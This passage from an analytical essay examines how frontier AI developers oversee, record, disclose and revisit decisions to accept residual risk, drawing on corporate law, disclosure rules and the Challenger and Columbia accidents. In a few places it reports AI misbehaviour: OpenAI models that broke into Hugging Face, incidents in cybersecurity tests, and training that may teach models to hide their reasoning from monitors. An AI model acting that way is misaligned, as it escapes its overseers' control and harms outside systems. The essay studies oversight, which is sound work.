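|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The board, and a safety committee of the foundation that controls the company | Safety test results for major releases | The committee's chair has declined to say whether it ever halted a release |
| Anthropic | The board; a trust can replace most of the directors | The company's risk reports | The trust has appointed directors; no well-known case of a blocked launch |
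| Meta | The board, whose members Mark Zuckerberg can replace | No special duty beyond general law | No well-known case |
| xAI (part of SpaceX) | The board of SpaceX, which Elon Musk controls | No special duty beyond general law | No well-known case |

The general law on directors' duties also covers the quarterly staff reports that SB 53 requires. A director who has read such a report cannot easily claim later that nobody raised the problem it describes.

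OpenAI's arrangement dates from October 2025, when it reorganised after negotiations with the attorneys general of Delaware and California. A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, appoints and can remove the operating company's directors. On safety and security questions, those directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' profits. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require extra safeguards or stop a release, even if the model meets the company's own risk limits. This direct power over releases is, on paper, the strongest that any body of this kind has at a frontier developer.

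We know much less about how the committee uses its power. Its chair, Zico Kolter, told the Associated Press in November 2025 that he could not say whether it had ever stopped or changed a release, because its proceedings were confidential. Its part in OpenAI's pauses in 2026 is also unclear. Some confidentiality is reasonable, but the committee could publish how many launches it delays or restricts each year without revealing anything useful to an attacker.

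OpenAI's history also shows that a board may be unable to enforce a decision it has the legal power to make. When its board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, nearly all the employees threatened to leave, investors pressed for his return, and he was back within five days. A board that stopped a valuable launch might face similar pressure.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect and remove a majority of the company's directors. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* says the trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in the company, so that they can weigh the public's interests more fairly. The trust does not manage the company and cannot itself dismiss the chief executive, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*. If it objected to a launch, it would have to persuade or replace the directors, which might take too long to stop the launch. Its main influence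 is probably through its choice of directors.

Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that they closed at $88.91 on 20 November, above the $83 offer price. The listing could have made the company more vulnerable to investors who wanted faster launches, but its share structure limits their influence. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) notes that the public can buy only one of the five classes of shares.

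Anthropic's seven founders jointly hold a special share with 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of the directors whom the trust does not choose. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that each founder has one vote on how to use the share, so while all seven remain, any four can outvote all outside investors combined. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. He expects the founders to keep running Anthropic as long as enough of them stay, and describes the trust as a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

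The board also has a safety and risk committee, whose members are Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* adds that the trust's power over the board exempts Anthropic from some of the stock exchange's usual rules. The company used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and the sister of its chief executive, on the nominations and governance committee. So one of the executives whom the board supervises has a say in how the board works.

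This structure protects Anthropic's leaders if they want to delay a launch for safety. The company warns investors that the structure may lead to decisions that conflict with investors' financial interests, as The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* reports. The structure also protects the founders if they want to launch against outside advice, unless the trust's directors are willing to stop them.

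The Straits Times points out that Meta resisted shareholder proposals on children's safety for years before it agreed in August 2026 to pay up to $18 billion to settle the matter. The shareholders behind the proposals had seen the danger to the company early, but they could not outvote Zuckerberg, who controls about 60% of the votes.

Musk has similar control over SpaceX, which took over xAI in February 2026 and has since listed its shares. xAI gave up its status as a public benefit corporation in 2024. SpaceX moved its legal home from Delaware to Texas the same year, so the Delaware cases do not bind its directors. Texas also lets listed companies set a minimum stake, as high as 3% of the shares, that shareholders must own before they can sue on the company's behalf. At a company worth $1 trillion, 3% would be $30 billion.

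### Shareholder suits against AI developers

Shareholders have had little opportunity to test in court how the oversight duty applies to directors of a company developing frontier models. The general public cannot buy OpenAI's shares, and people who bought Anthropic's shares in November 2026 can generally sue only over what its directors have done since the purchase. These suits also tend to follow a large loss to the company, and a model can cause a lot of harm to outsiders before the company suffers such a loss.

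The closest precedent is a case about privacy at Meta. Shareholders claimed that Zuckerberg and other directors had knowingly let the company break a 2012 agreement with the US government on users' data, the kind of lawbreaking for profit that Strine condemned in Massey. Although Zuckerberg, the founder, controlled the shareholder vote, the case went to trial in July 2025, and the defendants settled on the second day for $190 million.

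OpenAI's response to its employees' warnings in 2026 shows how hard a similar claim about AI safety would be to win. Under the McDonald's ruling, officers can be liable for ignoring a red flag in their own area. But investors would have to prove that the executives who reportedly prioritized the release date knew they were neglecting their duty. If the executives had honestly but wrongly judged that the risk was small, they would probably win.

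### Would a stricter duty make companies safer?

Leaders who can escape blame by not knowing about a risk have a reason not to ask about it. Shapira and Zingales want courts to develop the oversight duty further because of what they found at DuPont. Scientists, engineers and lawyers at the company wrote many documents about PFOA, but none showed that the directors or the chief executive were actively involved. The lawyer who fought DuPont believed that the chief executive really had not known how dangerous the chemical was.

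They propose that judges treat missing records as evidence against the directors when a risk is central to the business. They also want judges to apply the duty fully to giant companies, where a director can plausibly claim that one chemical among hundreds never came up. They think knowledge is even more scattered in such companies, so the duty matters more there than at a company like Blue Bell.

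Delaware's judges have already moved some way in this direction. In the Boeing case, Zurn assumed that if the company had not produced a document that would have helped the directors, no such document existed. Shapira and Zingales report that law firms responded to the recent rulings by telling boards to put risk on the agenda and keep careful records. To do so, directors have to ask staff for written reports, and staff have to record problems they might otherwise have left out.

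One objection is that the threat of a lawsuit makes people write less. DuPont had a company lawyer run workshops on what not to put in writing. Counting missing records against directors gives them less reason to avoid keeping records, but Delaware's legislature weakened this remedy in 2025. Shareholders who investigate a company can now usually see only formal papers such as board minutes and presentations. The new rules would have made it much harder for Boeing's shareholders to get the internal emails their case relied on.

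Another objection is that liability produces paperwork rather than safety, and Boeing's record partly supports it. Before the crashes, Boeing had an audit committee, an annual review of its main risks and board slides that called safety an "enduring value", but nobody used them to examine MCAS. After the crashes, the board's new committee held 18 fact-finding sessions, more than half of which had only one director present. In January 2024, a panel blew out of a 737 MAX in flight because workers had left out four bolts. The reforms clearly did not fix Boeing's factories, though one accident doesn't show that they achieved nothing.

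The paperwork objection is strongest where the board already understands the risk. Judges ask whether directors made an honest effort to stay informed, not whether they chose well, so a board can discuss a report on the 5% risk every quarter, record its reasons and decline the monitoring system each time. A stricter duty would help more in cases like DuPont's and Boeing's, where the directors apparently did not know what their staff knew. If they had known, some might have insisted on a safeguard, and the rest could not have blamed their ignorance afterwards.

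How a board spends its time probably matters more than how many reports it receives. Five days after the second 737 MAX crash, the Boeing director Arthur Collins recommended that the board devote an entire meeting to quality and safety. He had served on the board of Medtronic, a medical device maker, which began every meeting with product safety before discussing profits or the share price. He wrote that, as a result, everyone in the company understood that safety came first.

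## Recording and disclosing the decision

Directors, regulators and injured customers who want to know why a company declined a safeguard depend on records made at the time, but company lawyers often prefer that no one make them. AI developers now have to publish part of what they know about the risks they leave in place, but they seldom have to explain why they left them.

### What a usable record holds

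A good acceptance record lets a stranger reconstruct the decision. It includes the risk and who would suffer the harm, the options and their costs, the reviewers' advice, the reason for declining to mitigate, the name of the person who signed, and a review date. The guidance for internal auditors covers most of this but leaves out the options and the review date.

Suppose the invented developer has a risk limit of 2% a year and launches without the monitoring system anyway. Its record could be this short:

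| Item | Entry for 3 March |
|---|---|
| Risk | 5% chance within a year of an incident causing $10 billion in damage, of which outsiders would bear $9 billion. Our limit is 2%. |
| Options | Install the monitoring system first: $160 million, including $140 million of business lost to a competitor; risk falls to 1%. Launch without it: risk stays at 5%. Cancel the launch. |
| Advice | The safety team recommends installing the system. Internal audit objects to launching without it. |
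| Decision and reason | Launch without it. The competitor launches this month, and we do not expect to win back customers we lose. |
| Signed | Chief executive; the board approved the exception to the limit. |
| Review | 3 June, or earlier if the competitor installs a similar system or new tests raise the estimate. |

The recorded reason for not mitigating a risk has to be specific enough that it could turn out to be wrong. If the company writes that it expects a competitor to launch in March, a reviewer in June can check whether that happened, whereas "commercial considerations" would cover almost anything. The company should also give a copy of the record to someone outside the launch team on the same day, so that nobody can change it after an incident to make the decision look better.

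*Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) points out that ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI, already requires a company to list every control and justify in writing why it included or excluded each one. This is close to a written reason for declining a mitigation, but the list might not include a new safeguard proposed by the company's own staff.

### An override that somebody has to sign

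The British government has a procedure for recording an override, which is a decision to proceed against official advice. The most senior official in each department is usually its accounting officer, who answers to Parliament for the department's spending. Under the Treasury's handbook *Managing Public Money*, the accounting officer must object to a proposal unless the law allows the spending, the proposal meets the standards of conduct Parliament expects, it is good value for money, and the department can carry it out. The minister can still go ahead, but only by giving the official a written order, called a ministerial direction.

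The official then carries out the order, and the minister answers for the decision. The official sends the papers to the head of the National Audit Office, who passes them to the parliamentary committee that examines public spending. The government normally publishes the letters, though it can delay publication if there is a good reason for confidentiality.

In April 2022, for example, Matthew Rycroft, the top official at the Home Office, objected to a plan to send asylum seekers to Rwanda. He wrote that the plan would be good value only if it deterred people from making the journey to Britain, and that the evidence for this was too uncertain. The Home Secretary, Priti Patel, replied that it would be imprudent to let the lack of precise modelling delay the policy, and directed him to proceed. The next government cancelled the scheme in 2024 and put its cost at £700 million.

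Anyone can read in the letters what the objection was and why Patel overruled it, though the letters aren't enough to determine whether she was wrong to go ahead given what she knew. By contrast, investigators at General Motors could not establish who had made which decisions about the ignition switch.

An AI developer could adopt much the same procedure. If the head of safety believed a launch would break the company's limit, the chief executive could still order it, but only in a signed letter that went to the board at once and became public after, say, six months. The main difficulty is that the head of safety works for the chief executive, while an accounting officer has a separate duty to Parliament. Officials also have a selfish reason to ask for a direction, because it moves the blame to the minister. A head of safety would need similar protection, and probably also a rule that the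 chief executive could not dismiss them without the board's consent.

### Why companies avoid such records

The developer's lawyers would probably hate the record of 3 March, because the victims' lawyers could obtain it and read it to a jury if the incident happened. The usual cautionary example is the Ford Pinto, a small car sold in the 1970s.

In 1973 two Ford employees, Grush and Saunby, wrote a memo on the cost of preventing fuel leaks when vehicles roll over. The change would cost $11 per vehicle, or $137 million for 12.5 million vehicles. They estimated that it would prevent 180 deaths, 180 serious burn injuries and the loss of 2,100 vehicles. Valuing these at $200,000, $67,000 and $700 each, they put the benefit at $49.5 million. *Mother Jones* magazine publicised the memo in 1977, and many people came to believe that Ford had used this calculation to decide against fixing the Pinto's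 fuel tank.

Gary Schwartz, a law professor, corrected the story in *The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case* (1991). Ford had prepared the memo for the federal car safety regulator, which was considering a rule on rollovers. The 12.5 million vehicles were a year's sales by all manufacturers, and the $200,000 was based on the regulator's own figure. The Pinto was notorious for a different danger, catching fire when another car hit it from behind. In the best-known Pinto trial, the judge did not let the jury see the memo.

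Schwartz's correction does not clear Ford. In 1981, a California appeals court found evidence in the same case that Ford's managers knew from crash tests that the fuel tank was vulnerable and had put off inexpensive improvements to save money. The jury had awarded $125 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish the defendant rather than compensate the victim, but the trial judge cut this to $3.5 million.

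A similar memo did reach a jury in a 1999 case against General Motors. In the 1973 memo, GM engineer Edward Ivey multiplied 500 deaths a year in fuel fires by $200,000 each and divided the total by the 41 million GM cars on the road, which gave about $2.40 per car. The Los Angeles jury ordered the company to pay $4.8 billion in punitive damages, which the judge reduced to $1.09 billion.

In *Corporate Risk Analysis: A Reckless Act?* (2000), the economist W. Kip Viscusi tested whether the analysis itself angers jurors. Almost 500 jury-eligible people read about a car company that had not paid for a design change to prevent fatal fires. In some versions, the company had never analysed the risk. In others, it had compared the cost of the change with the value of the lives the change would save, and found that the cost was higher. Depending on the version, it valued each life at roughly what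 a court would award in compensation or at the higher figure that regulators used.

The mock jurors punished the company more heavily when it had done the analysis. They also set higher awards when it had used the higher value of life, although a company that uses a higher value will buy more safety. Viscusi suggests that they treated the company's figure as a starting point and chose an award above it.

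The experiment has weaknesses. Its participants read short descriptions and, unlike a real jury, did not deliberate together. Exxon also paid for part of a body of mock-jury research that includes a book with a version of this experiment, and the US Supreme Court declined in 2008 to rely on that research because of the funding. But the result fits how companies behave. DuPont, for example, held workshops on avoiding a paper trail, which makes sense if executives fear their own documents more than they value them.

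### Whether the law should protect honest analysis

Viscusi has proposed that companies should not face punitive damages for conducting a responsible risk analysis that values lives as highly as regulators do. This would protect fewer companies than it seems to. The hypothetical developer's monitoring system would avert $400 million of expected harm for $160 million. An honest analysis would therefore favor buying it, and a company that declined could hardly claim to have relied on the analysis. The protection would help a company in the position Ford's memo described, where the measure costs more than all the harm it prevents.

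A company could skew its analysis to get this protection. If the developer's staff put the estimate at 1.5% instead of 5%, the system would seem to prevent only $120 million of harm, less than the system costs, and the company would be protected. It would be hard to prove that the 1.5% was dishonest, because nobody has accident records for this kind of incident. A court could reduce the problem by protecting only estimates made by staff outside the launch team and seen by an outside evaluator before the launch.

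Some companies have gone further and asked for a right to keep their safety reviews out of court. Many US states give hospitals a similar right for doctors' reviews of each other's mistakes. In 1992, a federal appeals court refused to extend it to a cruise line's routine safety reviews, reasoning that companies have enough other reasons to carry them out. Such secrecy could shield wrongdoing. Most of what the public knows about DuPont and PFOA comes from internal documents the company had to hand over in lawsuits.

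The Environmental Protection Agency's audit policy is a better model. A company that finds its own violation, reports it within 21 days and corrects it promptly can avoid the part of the fine that reflects how serious the violation was, but it still has to pay back any significant savings from breaking the rule. A similar policy for AI could reduce punitive damages, but only for a developer that had filed its acceptance record with a regulator before the incident. Victims would keep their full right to compensation.

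### What the law requires developers to disclose

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and, with each new frontier model, a report summarising their assessments of catastrophic risk. They must also send the state's emergency services office a summary, normally every three months, of the risks from using their models internally. They may leave out trade secrets and details that would help an attacker, but they must then keep the full version for five years and, as far as they safely can, describe what kind of material they removed and why.

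The state can fine a large developer up to $1 million per violation for failing to follow its own framework, failing to publish or file a required document, or making a materially false statement about catastrophic risk. If the invented developer's published limit was 2% and it launched at 5%, it would be risking a $1 million fine to save $160 million, assuming the state counted one violation. The fine is far too small to change the decision. The developer's directors have more to fear from Delaware's judges, who treat knowingly breaking the law as bad faith.

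New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will require large developers to publish and follow a safety framework and to report serious incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have forbidden developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which would have made some decisions to accept a risk illegal. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing on amendments that removed the ban and brought the law close to California's.

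The European Union's Code of Practice requires the most detail about the decision itself. Before releasing a model, a signatory must send the EU's AI Office a report explaining why it considers the remaining risks acceptable and what safety margin it has left. The report must also describe how the company decided to proceed and which foreseeable conditions would undermine its reasons. The public gets at most a summary. Since August 2026, the EU has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models for breaking the AI Act, up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with $10 billion in annual revenue, the maximum would be $300 million.

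In its framework for meeting these laws, OpenAI commits to documenting why it considers a model's risks acceptable and when that justification might no longer hold. It estimates the severity and probability of harm for three of the Code's four risks. It is still developing a method for the fourth, harmful manipulation, and expects to rely mostly on monitoring after release.

### Anthropic's Risk Reports

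Anthropic publishes more about its reasons than these laws require. Under its Responsible Scaling Policy, it issues a Risk Report every three to six months. For each threat, Anthropic must describe the evidence about its models, the safeguards in place and the risk that remains. It must say whether it believes the benefits justify the risks, and why. It must also report any notable changes to its safeguards and any decisions to use new models internally since the previous report.

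When the risk from the whole industry is high and Anthropic relies partly on marginal risk to justify going ahead, the policy also requires the company to compare its safeguards with those of its competitors, as far as it knows them. The company must also describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

The February edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the first under this policy, rated the risk from novel chemical and biological weapons as low, with substantial uncertainty, and the other three risks as very low, two of them with the qualification "but not negligible". METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* points out that the rating for automated research rested mainly on a survey of 16 Anthropic employees, because the models had already passed most of the relevant tests.

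The final judgement on risks and benefits is two sentences long. Anthropic concludes that its work passes "a societal cost-benefit test" because the risks are low and its position lets it do useful things. The preceding pages give examples of these, such as developing safety techniques that competitors can copy and advising governments. But Anthropic doesn't quantify the risks or the benefits, and the alternative it considers is to stop being a frontier company.

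That comparison doesn't show whether a particular safeguard is worth buying, because an activity can be worthwhile as a whole even though the company has wrongly declined several ways of making it safer. The invented developer's model might bring society $5 billion in benefits and $500 million in expected harm, and so pass the test, but the monitoring system would still be worth $240 million more than it cost.

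Anthropic is franker about failures in the August edition of its *Risk Report* (2026). *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) describes an 11-month gap in the company's filters for dangerous biological requests. Anthropic also raised its rating to low for misalignment, the risk that its models act against their developer's intentions. In a later system card, the company attributed this rating to greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests.

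Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* quotes several other admissions. One is that Anthropic accidentally let some of its models' private reasoning affect their rewards during training, which may teach a model to hide its reasoning. This happened in at least 5.1% of training episodes for one model and 2.7% for two later ones. Mowshowitz thinks it is much better that the company disclosed such mistakes, but he worries about what it may have left out.

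The August report also discloses a known gap in Anthropic's monitoring, which "still doesn't cover all employees" or all use of its most sensitive computing clusters. Anthropic writes that it is working on this. The passage that thezvi quotes does not include a reason for the gap, the cost of full coverage, the name of the person who decided to continue without it, or a deadline.

Ratings in words are also hard to compare with costs. According to thezvi, the report cites estimates that the chance of someone developing and using a novel biological weapon is between 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 50 per decade, and puts the potential damage at ten or more times that of COVID-19. Anthropic notes that a 1% yearly chance of a COVID-sized disaster could mean hundreds of billions of dollars in expected damage. At the top of the cited range, about 0.2% a year, a disaster ten times as large would double that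 expected damage. If Anthropic's models were responsible for a hundredth of the danger, their share of the expected damage would be billions of dollars a year. A $100 million safeguard that prevented a tenth of that share would be well worth buying, even though Anthropic rates the risk as low.

Anthropic still concluded in August that its work passed the cost-benefit test, though Webull reports that the company acknowledged this could change as its models become more capable.

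### Redaction and outside review

Under the policy, Anthropic may remove material from the public version for legal reasons, to protect its intellectual property or people's privacy, or because publication would be dangerous. It must mark each redaction and try to explain it briefly. At least 200 employees receive the full version and could object if the public one were misleading.

Outside review is required only when the report covers a model that crosses the threshold for automating AI research and the redactions are so heavy that an outsider could not judge the conclusions. Reviewers then receive a nearly complete text and must comment on the redactions as well as the reasoning. The Long-Term Benefit Trust has also been able to request a review since April 2026, according to Anthropic, but it did not do so for the August report.

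Anthropic nevertheless had METR review two sections. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the company's internal version of the report. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (METR, 2026) also drew on extensive unpublished data. In the second review, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought the company's models had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold by July. The public learned of this disagreement in November, nearly three months after Anthropic's report came out.

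Anthropic explains in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that some information could help attackers or is commercially sensitive. Giving outsiders access is a sensible way to handle such information, but Anthropic writes the report and chooses most of the evidence in it. The research organisation GovAI considers the reports valuable for transparency but notes in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that they still rely largely on self-reporting.

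### System cards from other developers

Most other frontier developers rely on system cards or model cards, which Anthropic also publishes. These describe a model's tests and safeguards around the time of its release. A card is more timely than a periodic report but usually covers only one model, so readers can't use it to work out the total risk a company has accepted.

OpenAI's system cards usually state whether the company is treating a model as having reached one of its capability thresholds. In July 2025, for example, it applied its High safeguards for biology to ChatGPT agent as a precaution, although it had no definite proof that the model could help a novice cause severe harm. Such statements explain why OpenAI added a safeguard, but the cards seldom describe safeguards it considered and rejected.

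Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published the model card about three weeks later, explaining that the first release had been experimental. A large developer that did the same with a new frontier model today would risk a fine in California, which requires developers to publish this kind of report by the time of release.

### What large companies tell the public

Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2025) looked beyond AI developers in *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* They searched more than 30,000 annual filings by over 7,000 US listed companies for AI-related words. The share that mentioned AI as a risk rose from 4% for 2020 to 43% for 2024. They then read 444 sentences about AI risks from 50 of the companies. On average, a filing had 11 sentences about legal risks, 8 about competition and 5 about risks to society.

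Many of the statements were vague, and the filings often lacked details of what the company was doing about the risk. The largest technology companies tended to attribute harm to other people's misuse. This is partly because US law requires these filings to cover significant risks to the company or its shares. The invented developer might have to warn investors about the $1 billion of damage it would bear itself, but not about the $9 billion that would fall on outsiders.

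Saeri and colleagues examined a wider range of documents, including sustainability reports and statements of AI principles. Their sample was the world's 100 largest listed companies and a random 100 from the next 900. A language model searched 539 documents for mentions of 24 kinds of AI risk, and people checked its classifications. Of the 100 largest companies, 32% acknowledged no AI risk. For the largest 1,000, the estimate was 62%, with a margin of error of eight percentage points.

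In a separate survey, 272 experts rated how much harm each risk could cause by 2030. Their ratings had no clear relationship with how often the companies mentioned the risks. Of the 13 developers of general-purpose AI in the top 100, 11 acknowledged discrimination but only 2 acknowledged misalignment. The sample did not include OpenAI or Anthropic because neither was publicly listed when the researchers selected the companies.

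Saeri and colleagues accept that a company may manage a risk well without mentioning it publicly. A company may also mention a risk and do nothing about it. Saeri's team invited 173 companies to correct the record, and only 16 replied. Some evidence from another field suggests that disclosure changes conduct. When Britain required listed companies to report their greenhouse gas emissions, those companies cut them by about 8% relative to European peers. The effect might be weaker for AI developers, because emissions are much easier to measure than the risk from an AI model.

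The team had also planned to match each safeguard to the risk it addressed. They gave up because companies rarely provided enough detail, although 71 of the largest 100 reported some safeguard.

### What is missing without a reason

None of the main disclosure rules asks a developer to list the safeguards it declined.

| Item in a usable record | California's SB 53 | EU Code | Anthropic's Risk Reports |
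|---|---|---|---|
| Remaining risk | Summary of assessments | Required, with the safety margin | Required for each threat |
| Reason for proceeding | Not required | Required, mainly for the AI Office | Required, as a judgement on overall benefits |
| Safeguards declined, and their cost | Not required | Not required | Not required |
| Internal advice against proceeding | Not required | Not required | Goes to the board and trust, not the public |
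| When to look again | Not required for each decision | Conditions that would undermine the reasons | Next report within six months |

If the hypothetical developer published only that a 5% risk remained, readers would not know that an available system could have cut it to 1%, whether that system would have cost $1 million or $1 billion, or that the safety team had wanted it. Even a full account of the developer's reasons for launching could omit the system.

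The missing reason matters to governments too. A regulator who saw the record of 3 March would know that most of the system's cost came from competition, and that a rule binding both companies would remove that part of it. Companies are unlikely to volunteer this information. None of the 100 largest companies in the study by Saeri and colleagues acknowledged that competition might lead developers to release unsafe AI, although the experts ranked it among the most severe risks.

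A developer could wait a few months and then publish the reason for the decision, the cost and the name of the person who signed it, leaving out anything that would help an attacker.

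## Reopening the decision when the evidence changes

The hypothetical developer's record of 3 March ends with a review date of 3 June. If a company accepts a risk without setting a review date, the acceptance stays in force until somebody questions it, and few people have a reason to. The person who signed would have to admit a mistake, the product is earning money, and each month without an accident seems to show that the decision was right.

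### How NASA came to accept damaged seals

The best-known study of this process concerns the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. The contractor Morton Thiokol built the shuttle's two booster rockets in segments and sealed each joint with a pair of rubber O-rings. Under the original design, hot gas was never supposed to damage the rings, but the presidential commission on the accident, led by William Rogers, found that hot gas had damaged them repeatedly.

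| Flight | What inspectors found | What NASA and Thiokol did |
|---|---|---|
| 2nd, November 1981 | Gas had eroded a primary ring by 0.053 inches | Kept flying |
| 10th, February 1984 | More erosion | Calculated that erosion could not exceed 0.090 inches, and noted that a ring had sealed in tests with 0.095 inches missing |
| 15th, January 1985, the coldest so far | Gas had blown past the primary rings in two joints | Called the condition "not desirable but is acceptable" |
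| 17th, April 1985 | A primary ring in a nozzle joint had burned through, and its backup was eroded | Imposed a formal block on launches, then waived it for six flights in a row |

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan used the term "normalisation of deviance" for the way people in an organisation gradually come to treat as normal something that breaks their original standard. Each time shuttle engineers noticed damage, they officially recognised a higher risk, studied the evidence and found a reason to accept it. After the shuttle returned, they compared the next damage with what they had already accepted, not with a design that allowed none.

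Vaughan argued that the managers followed NASA's rules and believed the joint was safe enough. She rejected the popular explanation that they knowingly risked the crew's lives to keep to the schedule. Most of these decisions would count as informed acceptances under ISO's definition.

The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Rogers commission, objected to how NASA had calculated its safety margin. The rings were not designed to erode, so erosion was a sign that something was wrong, and the fact that it had stopped partway did not show that the rings were safe. The 24 safe flights were also weak evidence. If every flight had a 1 in 25 chance of disaster, there would still be a 38% chance of 24 safe flights in a row.

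On the evening before the launch, the forecast was well below freezing, and Thiokol's engineers expected the rings to be at about 29°F. Cold rubber seals more slowly, so they recommended in a telephone conference with NASA not launching below 53°F, the temperature of the coldest earlier flight. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for NASA, found the evidence inconclusive and asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April. He had some reason for doubt because gas had also blown past a ring on a flight at 75°F.

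Thiokol's managers asked for a break to talk privately. Two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, argued again against launching. A senior executive, Jerald Mason, then told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers decided, without polling the engineers, to recommend the launch. Boisjoly later testified that the engineers had been expected to prove the launch was unsafe, when normally somebody had to prove it was safe. The NASA officials who made the final decision never heard about the objection.

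### Foam on Columbia

NASA's rules also required that nothing fall off the shuttle's fuel tank and hit the spacecraft. The *Columbia* Accident Investigation Board reported in 2003 that insulating foam had come off on at least 65 of the 79 flights with usable pictures. NASA came to treat repairing the dents as routine maintenance.

In October 2002, a large piece of foam from near the front of the tank hit one of the boosters. Managers asked for a study of the cause but did not classify the strike as an anomaly that had to be resolved before the next flight. The study's deadline slipped until after *Columbia*'s mission. In January 2003, foam from the same part of the tank made a hole in *Columbia*'s wing. Engineers asked for pictures of the wing in orbit, but managers did not obtain them, and the spacecraft broke up as it returned on 1 February, killing its crew of seven.

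The board recommended that NASA try to stop the foam from coming off at all. It also called for an independent technical authority, funded from outside the shuttle programme, that would decide what counted as an anomaly and have sole power to grant exceptions to technical requirements. NASA's present technical authorities, who help dissenters, grew out of this recommendation. The board also said NASA would have to recertify the whole shuttle before flying it after 2010.

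The board saw the same pattern in both accidents, but Vaughan helped write the chapter that compared them, so its finding is not independent support for her theory.

### Is the pattern visible only afterwards?

Critics of such accounts point out that we know which warnings mattered because we know the outcome. The shuttle had thousands of parts whose failure could destroy it, and NASA had accepted known weaknesses in many of them. Most of those weaknesses never caused an accident. An engineer in 1985 could not have singled out the O-rings by looking for damage that everyone had become used to, because too many parts had it. Vaughan largely agrees and describes the signals about the O-rings as mixed, weak or routine at the time.

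But the data available before the launch were more informative than anybody realised. Damage to the O-rings between booster segments had occurred on all four flights with joint temperatures below 65°F but on only three of the 19 warmer flights whose boosters NASA recovered. On the eve of the launch, the engineers compared temperatures mainly among the flights with O-ring damage, which hid the difference. *Risk Analysis of the Space Shuttle* (Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley, 1989) used the earlier flights to estimate that the chance of a catastrophic joint failure was at least 13% at 31°F and about 2% at 60°F.

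Even this analysis benefits from hindsight, because the people who did it already knew to study temperature. The objection is therefore a good reason to avoid blaming individuals too quickly and to write down in advance which evidence would reopen a decision. A company that does this no longer depends on someone recognising the important warning at the time.

### Expiry dates and triggers

A risk acceptance with an expiry date lapses unless somebody signs it again, so it can't stay in force just because nobody had the time or attention to review it. The *Columbia* board found that NASA had granted more than 3,000 waivers for parts whose failure could destroy the spacecraft and crew, and had gone ten years without reviewing more than a third of them.

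In the invented example, the review on 3 June could change the decision even if nothing had gone wrong. Of the monitoring system's $160 million cost, $140 million was business the company would have lost by launching late. Now that the company has launched, the system costs only $20 million if engineers can install it while the model is running. In a year, the system would avert harm that would otherwise cost the company itself $40 million. The company would therefore save money by buying it in June, but might never notice this without a review date.

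Renewal can become a formality, as NASA's six waivers show. A company could require a more senior signature for each renewal, or refuse a second renewal unless the reasons had changed.

Some evidence should reopen the decision before the set date. A useful trigger specifies an event that two people would recognise in the same way, and what happens next. For example, the acceptance might lapse after two near misses within six months, and the board would then have to decide within ten days whether to renew it.

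If the trigger for reopening a decision is vague, the company gets to decide whether it has been met. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) asked in July whether the models that broke into Hugging Face had reached the Critical level in OpenAI's framework. One expert thought that, on a plain reading of the framework, they had. But the framework refers to unknown flaws "of all severity levels", which left room for dispute, and OpenAI did not answer the question.

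### What two near misses do to the estimate

A near miss is an event that would have caused the harm if one more thing had gone wrong. People often take it as reassurance. *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2008) reports experiments in which people who knew about earlier near misses chose riskier options than people who did not.

Suppose the invented developer renewed its acceptance in June, and by 3 September its model had twice got into an outside system before staff happened to stop it. To use these near misses as evidence, the company needs to know how many to expect for each real incident. Say the safety team wrote in March that it expected ten. A 5% yearly chance of an incident then implies about one near miss every two years. At that rate, the chance of two or more in six months would be only 2.6%.

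The estimate is probably too low, but two events are not enough reason to discard it. A simple method is to treat the original estimate as a record of one near miss in two years and add the new record to it. That makes three near misses in two and a half years, or 1.2 a year. With one incident for every ten near misses, the yearly chance of an incident rises from 5% to about 11%.

| How much the March estimate counts | Combined record | Yearly chance of an incident |
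|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 2 near misses in 6 months | 33% |
| As much as 2 years of experience | 3 in 2.5 years | 11% |
| As much as 10 years of experience | 7 in 10.5 years | 6% |

At 11%, the system would avert about $900 million of expected harm a year, including $90 million for the company itself. That $90 million is less than the original price of $160 million, so the near misses alone would not have changed a selfish company's decision in March, but it is far more than $20 million.

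The company has to choose the ratio of ten to one beforehand. If an executive could say in September that only one near miss in fifty leads to an incident, a 5% risk would imply 2.5 near misses a year, and two in six months would look ordinary. A quiet period should also give little reassurance, because under this method six months without a near miss would lower the estimate only from 5% to about 4%.

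### A new reviewer, and the power to stop

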